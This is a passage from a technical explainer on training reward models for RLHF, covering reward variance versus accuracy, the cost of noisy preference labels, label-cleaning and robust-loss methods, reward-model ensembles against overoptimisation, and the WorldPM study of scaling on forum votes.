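| C | −0.9 | 0.7 |
| D | −1 | −1 |

Best-of-N would pick the same response with either. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each response has an adjustable number (a logit) that determines its probability, and one step changes that number by

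step size × probability of the response × (its score − the average score).

The policy's responses average a score of 0 under the wide model and 0.8 under the narrow one. With a step size of 1, A's logit therefore rises by 0.3 under the wide model but by only 0.033 under the narrow one. After the step, the policy writes A 44% of the time with the wide model and 34% with the narrow one.

More steps can make up for a weak signal, but a KL penalty limits how far they can move the policy. With a penalty of β times the KL divergence, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(score/β). If β is 0.2, that policy writes A 99% of the time with the wide model and 51% of the time with the narrow one.

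Both reward models produce scores across the full range from −1 to 0.9, so rescaling the scores to a common range would not help. Rescaling separately for each prompt would help, but it would also magnify score differences between equally good responses.

Razin and colleagues measure the spread by the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses, which is 0.54 for the wide model and 0.007 for the narrow one. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

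(variance)^(−1/3),

where the variance is for the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. Cutting it to a thousandth makes this minimum time ten times longer. The result holds for true quality as well as for the reward model's own score. It assumes exact gradients and very small steps, which real training only approximates.

To test the theory, the team trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with five reward models of different accuracy. Another reward model, ArmoRM, defined true quality in place of human judges. The team also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order. This model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. Even ArmoRM's original scores initially worked less well than one of the trained reward models.

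After one pass over the training prompts, the correlation between variance and the gain in true quality was 0.83. For accuracy on the policy's own responses it was −0.28, and for an average of variance and accuracy it was 0.94. These correlations come from only six reward models. One was the perfectly accurate model with low variance, so the negative correlation partly reflects which models the team included. Accuracy mattered more as training continued. With the trained reward models, true quality levelled off sooner and could eventually decline.

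The choice of comparisons affected both variance and accuracy. One of the five reward models was trained only on pairs written by the policy, and another only on pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses by various models. ArmoRM labelled both sets. The reward model trained on the policy's responses had twice the variance (0.63 against 0.31) and ranked the policy's responses more accurately (66% against 59%). On UltraFeedback's pairs it was much less accurate (63% against 76%), so a test on those pairs would have favoured the wrong reward model.

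Variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so a reward model can suit one policy and not another. This could explain why the Llama-based reward models did well in best-of-16 but badly in PPO, since best-of-16 only requires the reward model to rank responses correctly. But Malik and colleagues didn't measure variance, and they also found that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they started from, which is another possible cause.

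High variance is not enough either. Razin and colleagues also tested four public reward models on several policies. The model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and true quality didn't rise as much.

Some ranking errors are also more harmful than others. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes accuracy measures that weight each wrong ranking by the harm it would do in reinforcement learning. These measures usually predict policy quality better than ordinary accuracy, though the correlation can still be weak.

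## Wrong labels: Anthropic's public dataset and experiments with corrupted preferences

Some of a reward model's ranking errors come from annotators who misread a response, click the wrong button or guess. The damage depends on how many labels are wrong and which comparisons they affect. Most experiments on label noise give every comparison the same probability of being mislabeled, which is the easiest case to calculate.

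### How many extra labels noise costs

Let p be the chance that a careful annotator prefers response A to response B, and suppose that a slip then reverses each label with probability e. A label for A can come from a preference for A that survived, with probability (1 − e)p, or from a preference for B that a slip reversed, with probability e(1 − p). Together:

chance of a label for A = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p.

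If e is 25%, a true preference of 55% for A becomes 52.5%. A still wins more often than it loses, as it does for any e below one half, but its lead over B is half as large. In general, the lead is multiplied by 1 − 2e.

A smaller lead is harder to distinguish from chance. With 400 clean labels, A should win about 220 and lose 180, for a lead of 40. Chance typically moves that lead by 20 in either direction. If a quarter of the labels are reversed, the expected lead falls to 20, no larger than the typical effect of chance. Restoring the original two-to-one ratio takes 1,600 labels, which give an expected lead of 80 and a chance effect of 40. The lead grows in proportion to the number of labels, but the chance effect grows only with its square root, so when a fraction e of the labels is reversed, the number of labels must rise by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)². Each label therefore carries (1 − 2e)²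 as much information as a clean one.

| Labels reversed | 5% | 10% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information left per label | 81% | 64% | 36% | 25% | 16% | 4% |
| Labels needed, compared with clean ones | 1.2 times | 1.6 | 2.8 | 4 | 6.3 | 25 |

These figures apply to closely matched responses. When 90% of careful annotators agree on a pair, 25% noise increases the number of labels needed about ninefold, but only from about 2 to 21.

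A reward model is seldom trained on several labels for the same pair. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that a typical dataset has half as many comparisons as responses, so each response appears only once. Labelling errors therefore have to average out across different pairs that share features, but a network that can recognise individual texts may memorise the wrong labels instead. If averaging works, getting 25% of the labels wrong is like throwing away three-quarters of the data. OpenAI and Anthropic measured a gain of about one point of accuracy per doubling of the data, and at that rate the wrong labels would lower accuracy by about two points.

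### Why people's errors differ from random flips

The Bradley–Terry model already allows for disagreement between annotators. Sun and colleagues derive it by assuming that each annotator adds a personal bias to the true score of each response and picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a bell-shaped logistic distribution, the chance of choosing A over B is exactly σ(r(A) − r(B)).

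On this account, annotators go against the true scores mostly when the scores are close. They pick the lower-scoring response 45% of the time when the gap is 0.2, and less than 2% of the time when it is 4. Flipping a random 25% of the labels raises the first rate only to 47.5% but the second to 26%. Random flips therefore put many more wrong labels on obvious pairs than human uncertainty would.

Wrong labels on obvious pairs are also more harmful. If one response answers the question directly and the other doesn't, reversing the label teaches the reward model to score direct answers lower. If both are equally direct, a reversed label teaches it nothing about directness, though it may distort the score of some irrelevant feature. The loss also has its largest gradients on pairs where the model's scores contradict the label by a large margin, as they do when an obvious pair is mislabeled.

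Random flips probably exaggerate the harm from hard comparisons for these reasons, but they understate the harm from bias. If annotators tend to choose the longer response when they are tired, their errors all favor length, and more labels of that kind reinforce the bias in the reward model.

### Looking for wrong labels in Anthropic's data

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, researchers at Fudan University examined the public version of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, about 170,000 comparisons. They trained ten reward models from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the same comparisons, each in a different random order. They defined a pair's preference strength as the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score, averaged over the ten models. A negative value means that the models on average gave a higher score to the response the annotator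 rejected, even though they were trained on the annotator's choice.

About 25% of the training pairs had a negative strength. In one such pair, about how to study for a test, the answer the annotator chose scored 5.86 lower than the other. Two clarifying questions about a running routine differed in score by only 0.003. A refusal to give out a singer's home address scored 9.16 higher than a response that supplied an address.

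The 25% can't be read as the share of wrong labels, because a figure near that would be expected even if many of those labels were right. Anthropic's own reward models disagreed with the labels on about 28% of held-out helpfulness pairs, partly because of the models' own faults, and a model that trains for one epoch has little opportunity to memorise labels that don't fit what it has learned. The rate of human agreement gives a similar number. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers about 63% of the time. If both groups were equally accurate and made independent errors, each would be wrong on about 25% of pairs, but this calculation also counts every difference of taste as an error.

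The Fudan team had GPT-4 relabel the validation comparisons, then sorted them by preference strength into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the group with the highest strength, 54.4% where the strength was near zero, and only 16.4% of the group with the most negative strength, where the reward models also disagreed with the label. This is good evidence that the method finds suspicious labels, although GPT-4 and the reward models could share a bias.

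Next, the team split the training data into tenths by preference strength and trained a new reward model on each. On the validation set, models trained on the weakest two tenths did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. The other tenths produced good reward models, though the strongest tenth did not produce the best one.

The worse-than-guessing result follows partly from how the pairs were selected, so it doesn't prove that the labels are bad. The weakest tenths contain the pairs whose labels contradict the pattern in the rest of the data, so a model trained on them alone should learn the opposite pattern. A minority of annotators who consistently prefer short answers would produce the same result as careless annotators.

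### Removing, reversing and softening the suspicious labels

The Fudan team tested removing suspect labels by training on subsets that began with the strongest pairs and grew to include weaker ones. Validation accuracy did not fall during training as long as the subset contained no apparently wrong labels. When the subsets began with the weakest pairs, it took a large amount of good data to overcome their effect. In OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, however, removing doubtful labels generally made the reward model worse.

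Reversing the labels kept the pairs in the training data. A reward model trained on the weakest fifth of the data did much better on the validation set with all the labels reversed than with the original labels. Softening the labels, which stops margins from growing without limit, also reduced the harm from the weakest tenth but had almost no effect on near-ties.

The team then trained on the whole dataset, reversing or softening only the suspicious labels, and compared the results with ordinary training. It measured accuracy against the annotators' labels, against GPT-4's labels, and on the pairs where the two agreed. On the last two measures, ordinary training fluctuated, and the corrected models were steadier and better overall. Ordinary training did best on the annotators' labels, though its accuracy there peaked at about 4,500 steps and then declined.

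Overfitting to noise, which is how the paper describes the advantage of ordinary training on the original labels, can't fully explain that advantage, because learning random errors in training labels does not help a model predict random errors in unseen ones. If ordinary training predicts annotators' unseen choices better, some of the reversed labels must reflect consistent annotator preferences that differ from GPT-4's judgements. Whether developers should correct such labels depends on whose judgement they want the reward model to learn.

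Correcting the labels also affected reinforcement learning. When the team trained policies using PPO without a KL penalty, the KL divergence rose sharply and erratically late in training with ordinary reward models, but steadily with corrected ones. GPT-4 judged the policies trained with corrected reward models clearly better on prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, and slightly better on requests for help. Each test used 100 prompts, so a small difference could be due to chance, and a judge other than GPT-4 would have been more independent.

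### Why estimates of noise differ so much

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated much more noise in the same data. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, they ran five public datasets through Cleanlab, a program that flags examples whose labels conflict with a classifier's predictions.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Examples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | people and a language model | 1.4% |
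| HelpSteer | people | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | language model | 6.1% |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | people | 39.0% |
| SHP (Reddit comments ranked by votes) | people | 47.8% |

The two high figures probably reflect the method more than the annotators. Pan and colleagues train reward models to classify each response separately as good or bad, and they count 321,600 examples in Anthropic's data, about twice the number of comparisons. This suggests that Cleanlab also processed the responses one at a time. But a preferred response is only better than the one it was compared with. A mediocre answer can win one comparison and lose the next, and a classifier can't predict which will happen without the other response as input. A flagged share near 50% may therefore mean that the classifier's predictions were no better than chance.

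The three datasets with low figures contain ratings of individual responses, which suit the method. Comparisons built from those ratings could still be less clean as training data for a reward model.

### Randomising labels on purpose

Researchers can avoid estimating label noise by adding a known amount. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this with HelpSteer2, whose annotators grade each comparison on seven levels from −3 (the first response is much worse) through 0 (about equal) to +3 (much better). The reward model, built from an 8-billion-parameter Llama, learned thresholds along with its scores. The thresholds divide the possible differences between two responses' scores into seven ranges, one for each level, and the loss is lowest when the difference falls in the range that matches the annotator's grade.

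The team replaced a share of the training labels with random draws from the seven levels. A random label can still favour the right response. If the annotator preferred the first response, three of the seven levels favour it, one is a tie and three favour the second. Randomising 25% of the labels therefore reverses the preference in about 11% of the comparisons that were not ties.

Random labels favour each side equally often, so randomising a share s of the labels multiplies the average lead by 1 − s, the same as reversing s/2 of them. For example, randomising half the labels is equivalent to reversing 25% of them and leaves about a quarter of the information. The table applies this to results on two benchmarks of response pairs, RewardBench (the predecessor of RewardBench 2) and RM-Bench.

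| Labels randomised | Wrong winner | Information left, roughly | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 100% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 56% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 25% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 6% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 0% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

The model scored near chance when every label was random, since it had nothing to learn, but it still reached 72% on RewardBench when three-quarters of the labels were random. HelpSteer2 has only about 8,700 training comparisons, so those labels carried roughly as much information as 540 clean comparisons. The starting model must already have contained much of what it needed to tell good responses from bad.

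Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that performance at 25% matches the clean baseline. It does on RM-Bench, but the RewardBench score fell by 3.9 points. Part of that drop may be chance, because the paper gives one score per condition, and other runs that should have scored almost the same ranged from 80.8% to 84.6%. Randomising three-quarters of the labels halves the information about four times, and it lowered the RewardBench score by 12.1 points, an average of about three points per halving. This is well above the one point per doubling in OpenAI's and Anthropic's experiments, perhaps because the dataset was small and the model saw the wrong labels repeatedly over five epochs.

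Errors about the strength of a preference did little harm. The team also moved labels one level up or down at random, and even when it moved all of them, the RewardBench score was 84.6%. A one-level move can turn a slight preference into a tie, but it can't reverse a preference.

### What noisy labels do to a policy

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* examined how wrong labels affect the policy. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and the researchers reversed 25% of the labels in one version of the dataset. They trained small reward models, mostly of 44 million parameters, for five epochs and used them to improve a 1.4-billion-parameter policy.

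They chose 25% because human annotators often disagree on about a quarter of comparisons. But two annotators who each make 25% random errors would agree only 62.5% of the time, so the experiment simulates noisier annotators than those. The scaling experiment described later altered 33.6% of labels.

Wrong labels made overoptimisation easier to see. With clean labels, the researchers struggled to observe it in best-of-N even with 12,500 responses per prompt, but with noisy labels, the gold score of the chosen responses rose and then fell. In PPO with noisy labels, preventing overoptimisation of a single reward model required a KL penalty of 0.2, which considerably limited the policy's quality.

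The proposed remedy is an ensemble of five reward models, trained on identical data but with different random seeds. Suppose that four of them give a response a score of 1 and the fifth gives it 6, while all five give another response 1.8. There are three ways to combine the scores:

| Rule | Disputed response | Agreed response |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Lowest score | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Average minus half the variance | 0.0 | 1.8 |

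Averaging still selects the disputed response because of one model's error. The other rules avoid this. In best-of-N experiments with noisy labels, they prevented overoptimisation, but averaging did not. In PPO, they needed a KL penalty of only 0.01 to do so, with no notable loss of quality. Results were similar with 35% of labels reversed.

For best-of-N, the paper reports that ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. These percentages may exaggerate the difference. Reward scores have no natural zero, so a percentage gain depends on where the scale starts. Win rates avoid this problem. When the researchers compared responses prompt by prompt, the variance rule beat single reward models 57.2% of the time with clean labels and 58.2% with noisy ones. In PPO the figures were 60.2% and 63.0%, with an uncertainty of about three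 points. The ensembles clearly helped, but these win rates are only weak evidence that they helped more with noisy labels.

An ensemble also can't remove an error that all its members learn. When labels are flipped at random, the five models can learn different errors, but if the annotators had consistently favoured long responses, all five would probably have learned that preference.

### A loss that cancels random flips

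Changing the loss is cheaper than training five models. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, use losses for which the loss at a margin m and the loss at −m always add up to the same constant, K. One example is the sigmoid loss,

loss(m) = σ(−m) = 1/(1 + e^m),

where e^m is the exponential function and K is 1. (In what follows, e is again the share of reversed labels.) A flip changes the sign of the margin, so the expected loss with noisy labels is

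(1 − e) × loss(m) + e × loss(−m) = (1 − 2e) × loss(m) + eK.

The last term doesn't depend on the reward model, and 1 − 2e is a positive constant if fewer than half the labels are wrong. The same scores therefore minimise both the noisy loss and the clean loss, and the developer doesn't need to know e. The ordinary log-loss lacks this property. Its values at m and −m add up to 1.39 when m is 0 and to about 5.01 when m is 5, so wrong labels penalise a model for being confidently right.

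However, the model learns more slowly from its mistakes with the sigmoid loss. At a margin of −3, the gradient with respect to the margin has a magnitude of only 0.045, compared with 0.95 for the ordinary loss. Pairs where the model's ranking strongly contradicts the label therefore have little effect on training, which helps if the label is wrong but hurts if the model is. The cancellation also does not restore the lost information, so the model still needs more labels than it would with clean data.

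The proof also covers annotators who tend to pick whichever response comes first, because shuffling the order turns that habit into random flips. It assumes that the chance of a flip doesn't depend on what the responses contain. If the chance e varies between pairs but stays below one half, the calculation above gives each pair a weight of 1 − 2e, so hard pairs count for less but still train the model toward the correct preference. If a shared bias makes most labels wrong for some type of pair, the weight becomes negative and the model learns the wrong preference for those pairs.

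### Leaving out the labels that don't fit

Pan and colleagues propose a loss that tries to identify wrong labels during training. Their reward model predicts the probability that a single response is good. For a batch of N responses, the method calculates the cost of matching the label of response i with the prediction for response j:

cost(i, j) = squared distance between the two responses' embeddings + loss of prediction j against label i.

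An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and similar texts have similar embeddings. The method then finds the set of matches with the smallest total mismatch, a calculation called optimal transport. Each label and each prediction can account for at most 1/N of the total, and the matches must add up to a share κ, such as 80%. The remaining labels go unmatched, and the reward model trains only on the matches. Pan and colleagues set κ to 1 minus the estimated share of wrong labels.

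In an example with four nearly identical answers, three are labelled good and one bad, and the model gives each an 80% chance of being good. Matching a good label to its prediction gives a loss of 0.22, and matching the bad one gives 1.61. With κ at 75%, the method keeps the good labels and drops the bad one. Ordinary training would keep all four and pull the predictions towards 75%. The distance term stops the method from getting a low loss by matching the bad label to the prediction for an unrelated bad answer in the batch.

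Pan and colleagues tested the loss on the three datasets that Cleanlab had found cleanest, after reversing 20% of the training labels. The average squared error on clean test labels fell from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF, from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, and from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback. The best of fifteen rival methods came close, with errors of 0.062, 0.066 and 0.108, respectively.

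Squared error depends partly on a model's confidence. A model trained with 20% of its labels flipped should predict 80% for a response that is certainly good, which adds an error of 0.04 even if the model ranks responses perfectly. But a standard correction for this effect still left an error of 0.083 on PKU-SafeRLHF, so most of the gain there probably comes from dropping wrong labels. Dropping labels brought the error down to 0.062 even without using the embeddings.

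The gains for policies were smaller. After 20 steps of reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy gave safe answers to 74.5% of the prompts in HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, compared with 72.7% for a policy whose reward model was trained the ordinary way. On two other safety tests, the gains were about 3 and 5 points. DeepSeek-V3, a language model, judged the answers.

The researchers measured all these improvements on data where they had flipped labels themselves at set rates. They did not test the reward models on Anthropic's data or SHP, where their noise estimates were highest. The closest evidence on real noise is the Fudan team's work on Anthropic's data, where the corrected models scored better against GPT-4's labels but worse against the annotators' labels.

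Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes correct labels agree with the labels of similar responses more than wrong ones do. A bias shared by annotators breaks this assumption. If they usually approve of long, padded answers, the method will discard the rare label that correctly marks one as bad, because it disagrees with the others.

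## Fifteen million forum votes: WorldPM

Developers can also accept noisy labels and collect far more of them. Votes on public forums are free. Anthropic pretrained reward models on such votes in 2021 but did not measure how the results depend on the number of votes. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured this in *WorldPM*, using about 15 million pairs of forum answers. The team, from Alibaba's Qwen group and Fudan University, trained reward models from Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters.

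### Turning votes into comparisons

Each answer's score was its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus one if the person who asked had accepted it. Two answers to the same question made a pair if their scores differed, and the higher-scoring answer was labeled as preferred. In one training pair, about finding freelance web work, an answer with 11 upvotes is preferred over one with 8.

To choose a forum, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums and tested its accuracy on benchmarks made by others. One further run used only the mathematics section of Stack Exchange.

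| Training data | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Checkable answers | Chatbot Arena votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 84.4% | 72.5% | 76.7% | 62.1% | 62.8% |
| Stack Exchange, maths only | 83.3% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 62.0% | 62.9% |
| Reddit | 77.0% | 60.7% | 59.5% | 59.4% | 55.1% |
| Quora | 69.0% | 60.9% | 66.1% | 57.7% | 60.2% |

Wang and colleagues attribute Stack Exchange's better results to its strict moderation. To check this, they removed pairs in which an existing 72-billion-parameter reward model preferred the answer with fewer votes. This raised the Quora model's RewardBench score from 69.0% to 85.4%, but the Stack Exchange model's only from 84.4% to 84.9%. Quora's votes therefore seem to conflict with the benchmarks' preferred answers much more often than Stack Exchange's do. Because the filter also passes on the existing reward model's preferences, the team left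 the Stack Exchange data unfiltered outside this test.

According to Stanford's guide to SHP, its dataset of Reddit votes, early comments collect more votes because more people see them, and a high score attracts further votes. SHP therefore includes a pair only if the winning comment was not posted before the other. WorldPM's labels depend on net votes alone, so some of them probably favor an answer because it was posted earlier.

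The guide also recommends pairs with a large gap in votes and warns that a model trained on one topic does poorly on unrelated ones. Wang and colleagues found no problem with small gaps or with transfer between topics. Models trained on pairs with a gap of one or two votes scored 79.9% on RewardBench and 75.2% on RM-Bench, while those trained on gaps of eleven or more scored 85.2% and 71.1%. The two groups were measuring different things, since Stanford tested its models on Reddit votes, where a model can benefit from knowing one community's tastes, and Wang and colleagues tested theirs on chatbot responses, where only general preferences carry over.

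For the main experiment, the team trained for one epoch of 1,536 steps, with about 10,000 pairs in each step. They chose large batches after finding that results kept improving up to 40,000 pairs per step. But every run in that comparison had 256 steps, so the runs with the largest batches also trained on sixteen times as many pairs as those with the smallest. The extra data probably explains most of the improvement. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a later reward model project, switched from 256 pairs per step to 10,240 and reported faster convergence but a negligible effect on performance.

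### Three kinds of test, three results

Wang and colleagues tracked the log-loss on twelve test sets, none of them from Stack Exchange, as the number of training pairs grew.

**Planted flaws.** Three of the tests pair a good response with one that reads well but contains a factual error, leaves something out or answers a different question. Here the loss fell as a power law for all three model sizes. A power law has the form

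loss = a × D^(−b),

where D is the number of pairs and a and b are constants, so every doubling of the data cuts the loss by the same percentage. If b were 0.1, for example, each doubling would cut it by about 7%. More data therefore seems to make reward models less likely to fall for polished but wrong answers.

Six tests use a program or an answer key to determine which response is right. They cover coding, maths, factual knowledge and following precise instructions. The 72-billion-parameter model improved steadily on all six. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two, but its loss rose on some of the harder tests, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The smallest model did not improve on any of the six.

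Wang and colleagues call this emergence, meaning an ability that appears only in large models, but three model sizes are too few to tell a threshold from a gradual change. The loss may also rise because margins grow rather than because rankings get worse. Even after the fine-tuning described below, the 7-billion-parameter model ranked only about 56% of GPQA pairs correctly, so margins larger than about 0.24 would be overconfident.

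**Subjective preference.** The last three tests use votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two unnamed chatbots; ratings by trained annotators from HelpSteer2; and GPT-4's judgements of helpfulness. The loss on these tests soon levelled off or rose. The smallest model did clearly worse than the others, but the 72-billion-parameter model was no better than the one with 7 billion.

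*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) likewise found only marginal gains from increasing reward model size from about 8 billion to 70 billion parameters. Several of its benchmarks concern writing quality, so its average score may resemble results on WorldPM's subjective tests more than those on the tests with checkable answers.

### Does style explain the flat results?

Wang and colleagues think the subjective judges and the reward model weigh style differently. As training went on, the model relied less on length and formatting, while many judges continued to favour long, heavily formatted answers. A model that loses a judge's bias will score worse on that judge's labels, even if it has become better at recognising useful answers.

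To test this, they adapted a method from LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), an analysis of Chatbot Arena votes. It adds style to the reward model's score margin m:

adjusted margin = α × m + β × (difference in style).

For length, the difference is (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B), which is then normalised. Answers of 300 and 100 tokens give 0.5 before normalisation. The other style features are counts of headings, lists and bold passages. The method picks the α and β that best predict the judge's labels, so β accounts for the judge's preference for long answers and the reward model is no longer penalised for not sharing it. In LMSYS's analysis, length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, and no formatting feature exceeded 0.031.

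Style control lowered the loss considerably on the Chatbot Arena and GPT-4 labels, and the reduction was larger for bigger reward models and with more training data. The largest model also now beat the 7-billion-parameter model, except on GPT-4's labels, where it remained slightly behind. Both findings support the explanation.

But the loss still did not fall with more training pairs, which Wang and colleagues call an "open question". Their account explains HelpSteer2 least well, because style control changed almost nothing there and the loss still stayed flat. Overconfidence can't fully explain the flat curves either, because the comparison fits α, which corrects the overall size of the margins, even when it ignores style. The models also had not reached the limit set by disagreement among judges. A 72-billion-parameter model trained without any forum votes reached 64.8% on Chatbot Arena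 with 7,000 ordinary comparisons and 68.1% with 800,000 from another dataset, so suitable data could still improve accuracy there.

*WorldPM-72B*, Qwen's documentation for the largest model, proposes a broader version of the explanation, in which a subjective judgement averages many qualities and training improves the model's match with some of them while worsening its match with others. HelpSteer2 offers some evidence, since its annotators also rated verbosity and complexity separately, and WorldPM's loss on those two ratings rose. Identifying what else lowers the average would require similar ratings of other qualities.

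LMSYS cautions that longer answers may be better for reasons the analysis doesn't measure, such as showing the steps of a solution. Controlling for length can therefore remove some real quality along with the bias.

A best-of-N experiment further supports the idea of a conflict over style. A 7-billion-parameter policy wrote 256 responses to each prompt, and WorldPM picked one, favoring shorter responses as its training progressed. On AlpacaEval, where the language-model judge is asked only for the best output, the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM did best after training on 600,000 pairs. On Arena-Hard, where the judge's instructions mention conciseness, it kept improving until about 10 million pairs.

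More votes did help with maths and code, but programs can now check much of that work. Reward models are hardest to replace where quality is a matter of judgement, which is why the flat results there matter. For those tasks, Wang and colleagues expect better annotation to help more than additional forum data.

### Long answers first, short answers later

The team also tracked how the model's preference for longer answers changed during training. They split held-out Stack Exchange pairs by whether voters had preferred the longer or the shorter answer. Very early in training, the model was right on 82% of pairs where voters preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% where they preferred the shorter one. Accuracy on the first group then stayed roughly level, while accuracy on the second rose with the logarithm of the number of training pairs.

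These figures imply that the early model overused length. Suppose that the longer answer wins 60% of all pairs. If the model picks the longer answer in 82% of those pairs and 43% of the rest, it picks the longer answer 66% of the time overall, more often than the longer answer wins. Length is easy to learn and is a real clue to quality on a forum, where a long answer often reflects more effort. Once the model has learned it, most of the remaining loss comes from pairs in which the shorter answer wins, and reducing that loss requires other clues.

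*A Long Way to Go* found the same bias in reward models trained on smaller datasets, where the overwhelming majority of confident mistakes came from choosing by length. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, models learned many exceptions only by memorising them, which didn't help with new ones. WorldPM never trained on the same pair twice, and its accuracy on unseen exceptions rose, so it must have learned something more general about good short answers.

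A reward model can also overcorrect and become biased against long answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models score correct answers to maths problems above incorrect ones, and some of the best models were less accurate when the correct answer was wordy. WorldPM had not reached that point on its own validation data, where its choices still correlated with length more strongly than the voters' choices did.

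### The drop at 12.6 million pairs

The training loss of the 72-billion-parameter model fell smoothly until about 12.6 million pairs, then dropped suddenly as the gradients briefly spiked. Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany" and suggest that the model had found a more general representation of preferences.

This is a hypothesis. Repetition of whole pairs can't have caused the drop, because no pairs were repeated, but a series of easier pairs or an instability in the optimiser might have. The paper shows the event in only one training run. Training again with the pairs in a different order would help to separate these causes, because a drop caused by easier pairs should occur wherever those pairs fall in the new order.

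The other results don't show a matching jump in ability. Arena-Hard performance had stopped improving at about 10 million pairs, before the drop. The team also fine-tuned the model from checkpoints at 5, 10 and 15 million pairs. Most of the benefit came by 5 million, and scores on checkable answers continued to rise fairly steadily. Comparing checkpoints just before and just after 12.6 million would test for a jump more directly.

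### How many ordinary comparisons the votes replace

Qwen recommends fine-tuning WorldPM before using it. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on three public datasets: HelpSteer2, with about 7,000 comparisons from human annotators; UltraFeedback, with about 100,000 labelled by a language model; and RLHFlow, a collection of about 800,000. They also trained reward models on the same data starting from ordinary Qwen2.5. The table shows the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter models without and with the forum votes, after style control.

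| Test | 7,000 comparisons | 100,000 | 800,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code (RM-Bench) | 60.8 → 69.3% | 67.3 → 70.2% | 72.2 → 73.5% |
| Maths (MATH) | 69.9 → 77.2% | 72.8 → 78.2% | 79.4 → 83.0% |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 70.2 → 75.0% | 72.4 → 75.1% | 79.0 → 79.3% |
| Planted flaws (OffsetBias) | 83.1 → 89.8% | 87.3 → 88.1% | 87.9 → 87.5% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 64.8 → 66.7% | 65.1 → 66.9% | 68.1 → 68.9% |

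The benefit of the forum votes is largest with 7,000 comparisons, at 8.6 points on code, which the paper reports as a relative gain of 14%. With 800,000 comparisons, most of the benefit is gone, except in maths. On all five tests, forum votes plus 7,000 comparisons did better than 100,000 comparisons alone. The votes clearly saved a large number of labels, but not necessarily exactly 93,000, because the datasets also differ in quality.

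Accuracy on Chatbot Arena also rose by about two points with the two smaller datasets, although training on more forum votes alone had not lowered the loss there. Training on the votes seems to give the model features that are useful for subjective judgements, and fine-tuning then adjusts how much each feature counts.

Much of the benefit for smaller models came from reduced style bias. The 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on HelpSteer2 gained 18.6 points on OffsetBias from the forum votes, but only 7.7 after style control. The larger figure is more relevant to training a policy, which can exploit any bias that the reward model still has. Safety was the main exception to the improvements. The largest model showed no consistent gain there, possibly because later forum training had made it more likely to favor refusing requests that only sound dangerous.

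The fine-tuning runs lasted at least two epochs, and the team kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. Selecting checkpoints this way limits the harm from overfitting, so these runs are not evidence that a second epoch helps.

Qwen also tried WorldPM in its own RLHF pipeline. It trained two 72-billion-parameter reward models on internal comparisons, one starting from WorldPM, and used each to train a policy, QwQ-32B. With WorldPM, the policy's score rose from 56.6 to 64.5 on an internal coding test and from 73.5 to 78.1 on creative writing, but only from 90.9 to 91.0 on AlpacaEval. Qwen trained only one policy with each reward model, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

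### Pretraining without votes

Even 15 million pairs, or about 30 billion tokens, is little data by the standards of language model pretraining, and other researchers have looked for training data that doesn't require votes. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) trains reward models to tell the outputs of different policies apart. The validation loss of these reward models also fell predictably as model size and computing power increased.

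Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, split web pages about maths into beginnings and continuations, and trained a reward model to score each true continuation above the others in the batch. Training on only 11 million tokens raised the average RewardBench 2 score by up to 7.7 points, though this compares the best checkpoint with the same network before training, which is a weak baseline. Their strongest model, with 7 billion parameters, scored 57.0, while the best 8-billion-parameter models in Malik and colleagues' policy experiments, trained on ordinary comparisons, scored 72.9.

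The gain was 7.7 points when the text could be cut mid-sentence but only 0.8 when cuts had to fall between sentences. Fan and colleagues attribute the difference to the wrong continuations the model had to reject. Allowing cuts mid-sentence kept neighbouring passages from the same page in a batch, so the model had to follow the argument to find the right continuation. Restricting cuts to sentence boundaries discarded many passages and left unrelated ones that were easy to reject.

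## Cleaning and filtering instead of adding: Skywork-Reward-V2 and HelpSteer2

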